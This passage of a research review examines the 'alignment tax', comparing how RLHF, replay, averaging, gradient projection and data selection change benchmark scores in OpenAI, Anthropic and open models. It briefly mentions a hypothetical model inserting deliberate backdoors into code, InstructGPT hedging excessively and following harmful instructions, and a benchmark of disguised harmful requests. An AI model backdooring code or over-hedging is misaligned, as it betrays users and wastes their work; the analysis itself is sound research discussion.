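| Ratio | 8 passages per answer | Up to 4 tokens per token of alignment data |
| Baseline for the tax | GPT-3 | SFT model |
| Replay's competitor | PPO without replay | Model averaging |

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that replay is better than doing nothing, which is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that averaging is often better than replay. Ouyang and colleagues don't report testing an average of the PPO and SFT models, so we don't know whether it would have beaten PPO-ptx.

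Lin and colleagues suspect that they replayed too little of the pretraining data to cover every ability. Their paper says the largest replay set equals about 0.03% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, but that is the figure for their 400 million tokens of alignment data. The largest replay set is four times that size, or about 0.13%. With either figure, coverage is only part of the explanation, since just 1% pretraining data in the mix kept the prediction loss of Apple's models steady.

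The ratio of pretraining text to prompts and answers may matter more. OpenAI's prompts averaged 166 tokens, and it capped answers at about 1,000 tokens. If its pretraining passages filled the model's 2,000-token window, InstructGPT was trained on more than 13 tokens of pretraining text for each token of prompt and answer. OpenAI also gave the pretraining gradient a large weight, whereas the OpenLLaMA team controlled the strength of replay only through the amount of text.

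Model size is a less likely explanation, because replay also worked on OpenAI's 1.3B model when the prompt contained solved examples. The training method could matter, because the OpenLLaMA team tested replay by fine-tuning the SFT model again on high-reward answers from a finished run, with pretraining text mixed in. Nobody has compared replay and averaging under PPO at OpenAI's ratio.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also tests replay in an open model, this time with PPO. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and tested it on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. The model scored lower after PPO than the SFT model did, but adding pretraining data made the drop smaller. The researchers show the result only as a bar chart and didn't try averaging.

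### Removing the part of an update that does damage

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Guanglong Sun, Siyuan Zhang and colleagues, changes the training updates themselves. The method, orthogonal gradient projection, needs a few hundred examples of the abilities worth protecting:

1. Choose small reference sets. The researchers used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, from two public datasets.
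2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. Each gradient points in the direction that would make the model worse on that set fastest.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂.
4. At every training step, compute the safety gradient g and subtract the parts that lie along the protected directions: g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂
5. Update the model with g′. Recompute the protected directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because they change as the model does.

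Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the update doesn't change the first parameter. For a small step, the change in loss on a reference set is roughly the dot product of that loss's gradient and the update, which is now zero. Larger steps can still increase the loss. The projection also removes changes that would have improved the protected ability.

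Sun and colleagues trained two finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples. Their alignment tax therefore includes only the loss from this safety training, not anything the models had lost earlier. The next table shows Qwen after SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with misleading changes to the text.

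| Qwen2.5 7B | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 44.83 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 3.33 | 77.55 |
| Safety training | 95.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 | 0.53 | 66.92 |
| With model averaging | 73.44 | 60.44 | 72.93 | 1.62 | 72.28 |
| With LoRA | 100.00 | 29.39 | 64.79 | 0.00 | 63.18 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 73.16 | 56.93 | 70.86 | 3.49 | 74.92 |
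| With projection | 97.14 | 63.96 | 70.64 | 3.03 | 72.35 |

Projection recovered 97% of the loss on IFEval and about half of the loss on AdvGLUE, without reducing safety on StrongReject. But it increased the tax on MMLU from 1.36 points to 2.86. Averaging the two models gave up much of the safety gain here, though the table shows only one mix, and a different α might have done better.

The results for Llama are less one-sided. Safety training cut its IFEval score from 67.28 to 43.25. Projection raised that score to 57.67 but lowered StrongReject from 99.87 to 94.48. Averaging raised IFEval further, to 62.11, but lowered StrongReject to 83.29. Which method is better depends on how much safety a developer is willing to give up for instruction following.

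The paper reports a headline increase in Qwen's "average performance gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% with projection. This figure averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. Its score rose from 0.53 to 3.03, which is only 2.5 more correct answers per hundred questions but a large change relative to the original score of 3.33.

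It is unclear how far the protection extends beyond the reference sets. In the DPO experiments, using only the helpful examples left the SimpleQA score at 1.94, and using only the truthful ones raised it to 3.17, as expected if each set protected its own ability. But in SFT, 200 school mathematics problems protected SimpleQA almost as well as the truthful examples (3.44 against 3.70), so the method may protect something more general than the chosen ability.

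The reference examples don't come from the test benchmarks, but the researchers compared settings on those benchmarks, and the refresh rate they adopted for DPO had the best IFEval score of those they tried. The IFEval score also varied between 61.18 and 64.33 with the number of reference examples, with no consistent trend, so differences of two or three points between methods may be noise.

Projection lengthens training, but by less than replay does. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in. Projection also requires storing the protected directions, each of which has as many numbers as the model has trainable parameters.

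### Choosing preference data that does less harm

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training algorithm unchanged and discards most of the preference data. Its method, BALIGN, gives each pair of answers three risk scores.

The method measures how strongly the starting model already leans towards one answer by subtracting the rejected answer's average log probability per token from the preferred answer's. A difference far from zero in either direction counts as risky. If the preferred answer is already more probable, the model has little left to learn from the pair, but DPO still trains on it as hard as on any other at first, because it measures progress relative to the starting model. If the rejected answer is much more probable, reversing that takes a large change. For Llama, a positive difference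 counts three times as much as a negative one, so +0.6 scores 0.45 and −0.6 scores 0.15.

DPO adds up log probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so when one answer is much longer than the other, its length can affect the update more than its quality does.

The score for similarity to general benchmark data compares the words in each preference pair's prompt and preferred answer with those in general capability datasets, giving more weight to rare words. Kim and colleagues argue that training on pairs with unusual vocabulary interferes less with a model's existing abilities.

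BALIGN rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on similarity, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. It then trains on those pairs with ordinary DPO.

To check each score separately, the researchers sorted Anthropic's preference data into five equal groups by risk and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each. The average tax on five benchmarks rose from 0.08 points in the group with the lowest preference risk to 3.48 in the highest. For length, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19, though not steadily. Similarity had no clear effect on the tax, contrary to the argument about interference, but the gain in alignment fell from 3.80 points in the least similar group to 1.67 in the most similar.

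The main experiment compared BALIGN with training on all the data and on a random 5% of it. The tax is the average drop in score from the original chat model on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval (writing code) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The alignment gain is the increase in how often the model assigns a higher probability to the answer people preferred.

| Model and training data | Tax: all data | Tax: random 5% | Tax: BALIGN 5% | Gain: all data | Gain: random 5% | Gain: BALIGN 5% |
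|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

Much of the benefit comes from training less. Training on a random 5% of the data was enough to remove between half and four fifths of the tax. Training on the full helpfulness data takes about 1,000 updates, compared with about 50 for the 5% subsets. BALIGN's clearer advantage is that its model learned at least as much in about 50 updates as the model trained on all the data. A run on the full data that stopped after 50 updates would have been a useful comparison.

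The differences in tax between BALIGN and random selection are also fragile. For Llama trained on helpfulness, the BALIGN model's average was 1.23 points higher, but 1.10 of those points came from HumanEval, where it solved nine more of the 164 problems. The random-selection model did better on IFEval, scoring 80.20 to the BALIGN model's 78.48.

BALIGN is also more closely tied to its test benchmarks than the other two methods. Kim and colleagues chose its settings using a reserved part of the same five benchmark datasets, and the similarity score also uses general capability data. They say they tested on the rest, but each of their HumanEval scores corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, the size of the full benchmark. So either the reserved part contained no HumanEval problems or it overlapped with the test set.

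Neither BALIGN nor gradient projection has been tested on DROP, SQuAD or translation, where InstructGPT lost the most. For those tasks, the OpenLLaMA experiments are still more informative, and model averaging is the easiest method to try.

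## Anthropic's finding of an alignment bonus in larger models

The remedies so far are based on the assumption that a model loses some of its ability in preference tuning. In 2022, Anthropic's larger models seemed to avoid that loss. The company's method grew out of a 2021 experiment in which its researchers started with only a prompt.

### Prompting and context distillation

Askell and colleagues worked with seven language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. To turn a model into an assistant, they placed their fourteen invented conversations before each question. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so it answers much as the polite assistant in the examples would. Prompting doesn't change the parameters, so it can't cause forgetting, but the extra text can make answers worse. The conversations also left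 free only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once.

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there when it isn't. The training minimises

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is any other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. Suppose the original model starts its reply to a request with "Sure" 60% of the time with the prompt and 10% of the time without it. If all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence starts at 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75. It reaches zero once the model in training starts its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time without the prompt.

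Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have a different effect. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning on that sequence teaches a model to predict texts that count up from 1, not to start with 64.

Askell and colleagues built the distillation data from equal parts pretraining text and material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They ran the prompted 52B model over this text, recorded its 50 most probable tokens at each position, and trained models of every size to match, so the smaller models were imitating a much larger one.

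On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, both prompting and context distillation slightly lowered accuracy. The loss hardly depended on model size, so the largest models showed no bonus. Formatting had a much larger effect across three versions of the test: the official one, which has odd spacing and punctuation, a tidier one from OpenAI, and a fill-in-the-blank version. The prompt didn't make the models any less sensitive to the format.

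The 13B and 52B models showed their alignment bonus on the two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs. HumanEval gives a model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then runs the model's code against tests. QuixBugs is a set of short buggy programs, which Anthropic rewrote as the same kind of exercise.

But the prompted models also saw the task in a different form. A user asked for help with the function, and the assistant replied that it had tested the code and knew it was correct. That reply alone might make correct code more likely. The experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the fourteen conversations.

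### How Anthropic trained its assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers talked with the models, mostly 52B ones, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which Anthropic treated as the worse one. Most of the paper's results come from about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

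Anthropic trained reward models on these choices and then ran PPO, as OpenAI had. Its recipe otherwise differed from OpenAI's in several ways:

| | InstructGPT, plain PPO | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | Seven, from 13M to 52B |
| Starting point for PPO | Briefly trained SFT model | Context-distilled model |
| Prompts for PPO | About 31,000 from customers | About 137,000 from crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 written by a language model |
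| KL penalty coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Longest answer in PPO | About 1,000 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Separate harmlessness data | No | Yes |

Anthropic had no separate SFT stage on answers written by people. Bai and colleagues describe context distillation as much closer to prompting. Half of the 350 million tokens used for context distillation were pretraining text, but the reinforcement learning used no pretraining text.

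Anthropic's KL penalty coefficient was a twentieth of OpenAI's, so a stronger penalty can't explain why Anthropic's models kept their abilities. The KL divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, which means the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues suspect they could have left it out.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Anthropic compared each model with its base model on seven benchmarks, with and without solved examples:

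| Benchmark | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | Choice of four |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | Usually a choice of four |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | Usually a choice of four |
| OpenBookQA | Questions that apply basic science facts | Choice of four |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuation of a scene | Choice of four |
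| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | One word |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | Short answer, with several accepted wordings |

When the prompt contained no solved examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the smaller models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. With examples, the 13B and 52B models did about as well as their base models. Bai and colleagues call the smaller models' losses "severe" and the larger models' gains modest. They place the switch from loss to gain at about 10B parameters, but they tested no model between 2.7B and 13B, so it could occur anywhere in that range.

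TriviaQA was the only zero-shot benchmark on which RLHF didn't help the larger models. It is also the only one of the seven that requires a model to recall a fact and state it without a list of options. The paper graphs the scores for each benchmark but gives no table, and it describes the TriviaQA result only as an exception to the improvement.

The researchers asked whether alignment training harms capabilities and answered with an "almost-categorical no" for large models. Their few-shot results support a more limited claim. If the bonus disappears when the prompt includes solved examples, RLHF probably taught the model something the examples also convey, such as what kind of answer is expected, rather than new knowledge. That still helps users who ask questions without giving examples.

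Bai and colleagues suggest a stricter test, that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them. Their models fell far short of it. Even on TruthfulQA, where RLHF clearly helped the large models, it closed slightly less than half of the gap.

On MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, Anthropic listed the answer options in the question. This tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, and it produced sudden jumps, which the researchers call "arguably misleading", in some of the graphs. The format could also make the bonus larger, since a model that RLHF has made better at following instructions may gain more from seeing the options, but nobody compared the bonus with and without them.

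Part of the apparent effect of size may come from a training procedure that suited the largest models best. Almost all the preference data compared answers from 52B models, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those of a small model. Small models were also harder to train stably, and Anthropic stopped some runs in its robustness experiments early.

### Results on code

In a separate experiment, Anthropic applied its usual conversational RLHF to models it had already fine-tuned on Python. The preference data contained very little code. HumanEval scores again fell for small models and rose for large ones. The researchers left out the 3B model because its training was unstable.

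RLHF narrows the range of answers that a model produces, which could hurt its performance when it gets several attempts at a problem. To check this, Bai and colleagues gave the 52B models between 1 and 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and kept the best. The RLHF model did better at every number of attempts.

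However, prompting the code model with a few short conversations, including a couple of coding examples, helped slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF therefore gives a small bonus compared with the unprompted code model and a small tax compared with the prompted one. The RLHF models also did no better than the originals when the prompt contained buggy code, although a helpful programmer would try to write correct code anyway.

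Anthropic found that its RLHF models were clearly worse than the Python-tuned model at predicting the text of both popular and unpopular answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. However, the RLHF models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones.

Bai and colleagues also argue that alignment training combines well with summarization. They tested this only on reward models, which judged summaries just as accurately after training on both alignment and summarization preference data. They didn't test whether an assistant trained this way writes good summaries.

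### One benchmark in common

HellaSwag is the only benchmark in both Anthropic's average and OpenAI's capability tests. Five of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple choice. None involves translation or questions about a supplied passage, the two kinds of task on which the 175B InstructGPT model had its four largest losses.

The scores that Ouyang and colleagues published allow an estimate of how much this matters, though neither company's paper includes one. Four of OpenAI's tests measure accuracy (HellaSwag, WSC, RTE and SST), and four compare the wording of a free-form answer with a reference (QuAC, SQuADv2, DROP and translation). At 175B parameters, without solved examples in the prompt, plain PPO raised the mean of the first four from 74.6 to 76.3, a bonus, but lowered the mean of the other four from 43.3 to 28.9, a large tax.

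The next table gives the mean alignment tax for all three sizes, calculated from unrounded means. Negative numbers are bonuses.

| Model size | Accuracy tests, zero-shot | Accuracy tests, few-shot | Free-form tests, zero-shot | Free-form tests, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | −5.8 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 6B | −7.2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 175B | −1.7 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 |

The tax on free-form tests is large at every size, with or without examples. The free-form means combine F1 and BLEU, which are on different scales, so they are useful only for comparing models on the same four tests. The bonus on accuracy tests is much less certain. At 175B it comes entirely from RTE, where the base model did little better than guessing. Without RTE, the bonus becomes a loss of 2.4 points. If every question counts equally, instead of every test, it becomes a loss of 2.9 points, because HellaSwag has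 almost nine tenths of the questions.

The few-shot loss of 2.0 points at 175B is just as fragile, because it depends on the 104 questions of WSC. Without WSC, it becomes a gain of 2.2 points. WSC is also an awkward fit for the accuracy group because the model writes out its answer.

At the smaller sizes, much of the zero-shot bonus comes from SST, the film review test. Without examples, the 6B GPT-3 labelled 61.6% of the reviews correctly and the PPO model 82.0%. With fifteen examples, GPT-3 rose to 93.0% and the PPO model to only 88.0%. The base model could evidently already recognise a positive review, and the examples showed it how to label one. Anthropic's zero-shot bonus, which also disappeared with examples, may have the same explanation.

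### Whether size explains the difference

Anthropic's explanation is that large models can learn many skills without sacrificing others, and that alignment is one more skill. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger pretrained networks forgot less when they learned new tasks.

Size alone doesn't explain the bonus in Anthropic's 52B model, because the larger 175B InstructGPT model lost 20.6 points zero-shot on SQuADv2, compared with 6.6 points at 1.3B. Larger models have more points to lose, but the loss also grew as a share of the base model's score, from 13% at 1.3B to 19% at 6B and 32% at 175B.

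HellaSwag allows a more direct comparison because both companies used it. RLHF raised the zero-shot scores of Anthropic's 13B and 52B models, whereas plain PPO lowered OpenAI's by 4.2 points at 1.3B, 2.7 at 6B and 3.8 at 175B. The choice of tests therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two companies' results, and an alignment tax on multiple-choice questions can still occur in a model above 10 billion parameters.

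OpenAI's 175B PPO run may have gone badly, which would make it a poor test of Anthropic's account. Some of OpenAI's other models fit that account better. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the SFT models lost 15.1 points at 1.3B, 12.1 at 6B and 6.6 at 175B. With pretraining data mixed into PPO, the gain on HellaSwag grew with model size, from 0.3 to 1.7 to 2.6 points. But on zero-shot DROP, the SFT loss grew with size, from 4.4 to 11.7 points.

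Later research on forgetting is also divided. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) trained models on a series of instruction tasks and found that forgetting got worse as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that the larger models forgot more because they started with higher scores. All of these models are below Anthropic's dividing line, and the training didn't use human preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence against the size explanation.

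Results from more recent models support part of Anthropic's finding. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tracked individual questions instead of average scores, which can hide a lot of forgetting. For example, if 8% of all questions go from right to wrong after post-training and 10% go from wrong to right, the average shows a bonus of 2 points.

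Harmon and colleagues also corrected for lucky guesses. On a test with k options, the share of questions that should switch from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor estimates the share of questions the original model guessed correctly, and the second is the chance of getting one of them wrong later. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, the product is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2% of the questions.

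For the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Mathematics improved substantially, which the researchers attribute mainly to tuning making existing abilities easier to elicit with a simple prompt. The paper's main text describes these gains as growing with model size, but a caption and a summary describe them as shrinking. The finding that larger models forget less is therefore firmer, but it doesn't by itself imply a growing bonus. The comparison also covers each developer's whole instruction-tuning process, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

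### Other explanations

The type of task probably explains a good part of the disagreement. In the OpenLLaMA experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, multiple-choice scores rose at first during preference tuning, while reading and translation scores fell. The model had 3B parameters and was trained on Anthropic's preference data, so a small model can show an early bonus on one kind of test and a tax on another.

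*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split in newer models. It compares alignment strengths of 0 and 2 on MMLU and on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

| Model | MMLU at 0 | MMLU at 2 | GSM8K at 0 | GSM8K at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.78 | 60.01 | 57.01 | 54.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.39 | 69.31 | 82.22 | 65.50 |

The paper calls the overall decline in reasoning slight, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's loss of almost 17 points on GSM8K. MMLU alone would not have shown most of the decline.

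Alignment may also reduce factual recall. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a test of short factual questions in Chinese, found that most models it compared did significantly worse after alignment. The score fell by 47% for Baichuan2-7B and by 28% for Baichuan2-13B. This resembles the exception Anthropic found on TriviaQA. The larger model again lost less, though two models are far too few to establish a trend. Some of the loss could come from models declining to answer questions they would previously have guessed at.

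Task type still can't explain the opposite results on HellaSwag, or why Anthropic's large models improved on LAMBADA, which isn't multiple choice. But LAMBADA answers are one word long, which leaves no room for padding, so the LAMBADA results are weak evidence of how those models would have scored on DROP.

Differences in training may also matter. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers, and Anthropic didn't. At 175B parameters, the separate SFT baseline averaged 4.4 points below GPT-3 on the four free-form tests, while the PPO model averaged 14.5 points below. Unless the SFT model that PPO started from was much worse than this baseline, most of the loss came from reinforcement learning, which both companies used.

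Two smaller studies suggest that the training method can change the result at a fixed model size. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna to rely on retrieved documents. Reinforcement learning lowered its scores on six datasets by less than 1%, and SFT lowered them more. Both methods noticeably lowered its score on GSM8K.

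*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) started from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. SFT lowered its average few-shot score, but training on answers together with feedback about them raised it moderately. If that holds up, a model well below 10 billion parameters can gain from alignment. But the base model's scores came from its original paper, while the researchers measured the tuned models themselves, so a difference in test setup could account for a moderate gain.

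Anthropic's limit of 128 tokens per answer may also have contributed, by preventing the drift towards long answers that lowers token F1. The preference data could have a similar effect, since Anthropic's prompts came from conversations and OpenAI's from customers, nearly half of whom wanted a piece of writing. Neither company varied these factors to measure their effect on benchmark scores.

The comparison between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also doesn't control for the amount of training. The tax in the OpenLLaMA experiments grew as the reward rose, so a lightly trained model could look better because it had changed less. Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They take this as a sign that the models stayed fairly close to their starting point. OpenAI doesn't report the divergence for its final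 models, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's models changed less.

Neither company reported the scores that would directly test the task explanation. Anthropic could have run its 52B model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation before and after RLHF, and OpenAI could have run GPT-3 and the plain PPO model on MMLU, ARC and TriviaQA. Separating the effect of model size from that of training would take another experiment, using the same training recipe for every model, preference data from models of each size, and an equal KL divergence from the starting model.

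## The claim that preference tuning makes models more useful

Benchmark gains like Anthropic's are one argument for an alignment bonus. Another is that if people usually choose a tuned model's answers over the base model's, tuning has made the model more useful to them, regardless of its score on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues used such choices as their main measure of InstructGPT's success, and the results were much more favourable than the benchmark scores.

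### What the raters preferred

OpenAI's contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues report how often they preferred the 175B InstructGPT model, the version trained with PPO-ptx, to other models of the same size:

| Compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a prefix that prompts it to follow instructions | 71 ± 4% |
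| SFT model | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and 50% would mean no preference. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization.

Raters preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, although the smaller model was much worse at answering questions about a passage. On SQuADv2, without solved examples in the prompt, it scored about 45 and GPT-3 scored 64.

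To check that the result didn't depend on the particular raters, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The two groups came from the same vendors, though, so they may have had similar tastes.

The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers wrote them for an earlier version of it. Most were presumably plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

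Not all training on instructions produced this gain. When GPT-3 was fine-tuned on a million examples of public language tasks from FLAN or T0, raters scored its answers to customers about the same as those from GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix in the prompt.

### How much of the gain is elicitation

The prefix doesn't change GPT-3's parameters, so any improvement it brings must come from eliciting abilities the model already had. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 falls from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 gets the prefix, so part of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 is elicitation too.

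The reward model's formula gives a rough idea of how large that part is. It converts a win rate P into a lead of log(P / (1 − P)) points:

- lead over plain GPT-3: log(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- lead over GPT-3 with the prefix: log(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90

By this measure, the prefix alone closes 48% of the gap, but given the margins of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 64%. The calculation also assumes that the models can be ranked on a single scale, which the ratings fit only roughly. For example, the calculation ranks GPT-3 with the prefix slightly above the SFT model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues rank it below.

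The remaining gap doesn't necessarily reflect new ability. The prefix was the best that two people found in an hour each, and a better one might have closed more of the gap. OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. It reasons that the training used too little compute and data, relative to pretraining, to teach the model much that was new.

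Some of Ouyang and colleagues' examples fit this description. They asked both 175B models what a list does in a short Python program. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though not quite correctly. But GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time. On the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. In reply, the user Jozdien showed that a simple prompt gets a base GPT-3 model to follow instructions, but after a few lines the model started to repeat itself and invent new questions.

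An elicited gain, like Anthropic's zero-shot bonus, helps casual users. But it is weaker evidence that alignment makes a model more capable, because a skilled prompt writer could already get much of the same performance from the base model.

### What the ratings leave out

The raters had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer who wrote it wanted and what the answer was for. Most of the customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the group leaned towards the company's own networks and wasn't typical of users in general.

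Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, because of cost. When several did, they agreed about 73% of the time. Random disagreement mostly averages out over many comparisons, but an average can hide a group that consistently prefers the other model.

Raters can also reward a habit that makes answers worse. OpenAI told its contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight.

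For a claim about alignment, the biggest omission is harmful requests. OpenAI asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final ratings, because those were what it really cared about. InstructGPT still won under the final instructions, but the prompts were ordinary customer requests, and harmful content was too rare in the answers to show significant differences between models.

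The InstructGPT researchers say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Its preference results therefore mainly show that training a model to be helpful makes it more helpful, and they provide little evidence about how much usefulness a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

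### The 2024 argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post, extends the claim from one model to alignment research in general. Its writers had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

The post's main example is GPT-4, which its writers call "far more useful and far more aligned" than its base model. They add that alignment has made almost every leading model more capable, the opposite of what they think an alignment tax predicts. They also note that all the major AI companies use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment. They think these companies use it because they couldn't compete otherwise.

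The writers want researchers to look for more techniques like this. They argue that commercial pressure towards more powerful AI is too strong to resist, so companies have little reason to adopt a safety technique that has no effect on capability, but would willingly adopt one that also made models more capable. At best, such a technique would remove the risk of human extinction and be so useful that nobody could build competitive advanced AI without it. They call this possibility speculative and don't expect RLHF to be that technique.

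The GPT-4 example is a judgement, because the post gives no test, prompt or scoring rule for the comparison with the base model. GPT-4's base model would probably look better with a good prefix, as GPT-3 did. Widespread adoption is stronger evidence that RLHF makes products more valuable, but a company might adopt it only because it makes models more helpful.

### Two names for one measure

One commenter objected that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in this argument, since an AI that ignores its instructions is neither. If both words refer to following instructions, training a model to follow instructions will improve both usefulness and alignment, and the result is not evidence for or against a trade-off.

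The commenter also gave a hypothetical example of a positive tax. A base model might usually be reluctant to work but sometimes write professional code, occasionally with a subtle and deliberate backdoor. The tuned model would reliably write beginner's code without backdoors. People might well prefer the tuned model, even though it had lost some of the base model's best performance.

Usefulness and safety conflict on some requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb. The helpful answer would be instructions, but a harmless model has to refuse. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. Any test of whether making a model safer makes it less useful therefore has to include both harmful requests and harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse.

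### The comparison with a helpful-only model

Another commenter proposed a model tuned with the same method, but only to be helpful, as a better baseline than the base model. The commenter argued that if raters ignored harmlessness, the resulting model would probably lose no capability and might gain some. On that comparison, the harmlessness part of RLHF has a tax of zero or more, and the bonus over the base model comes from the helpfulness part.

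The post's writers replied that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how a developer uses them, while others inherently improve both. They consider RLHF the best example of the second kind. They added that GPT-4 differs from its base model in much more than its refusals.

That is true, but a helpful-only GPT-4 would presumably differ from the base model in most of the same ways. The reply supports RLHF as a whole but does not show whether the safety training adds any capability.

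OpenAI published the comparison the commenter wanted in the same year. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compares a helpful-only model, which OpenAI trained with SFT and PPO on data containing no unsafe requests, with two safety-trained versions. One version's training added safety data from human annotators, which made up only about 3% of the SFT data and 1% of the reward model's data.

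For the other version, they added a score based on written rules. A second language model estimates how likely it is that certain statements about an answer are true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The total reward for an answer y to a prompt x is then

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

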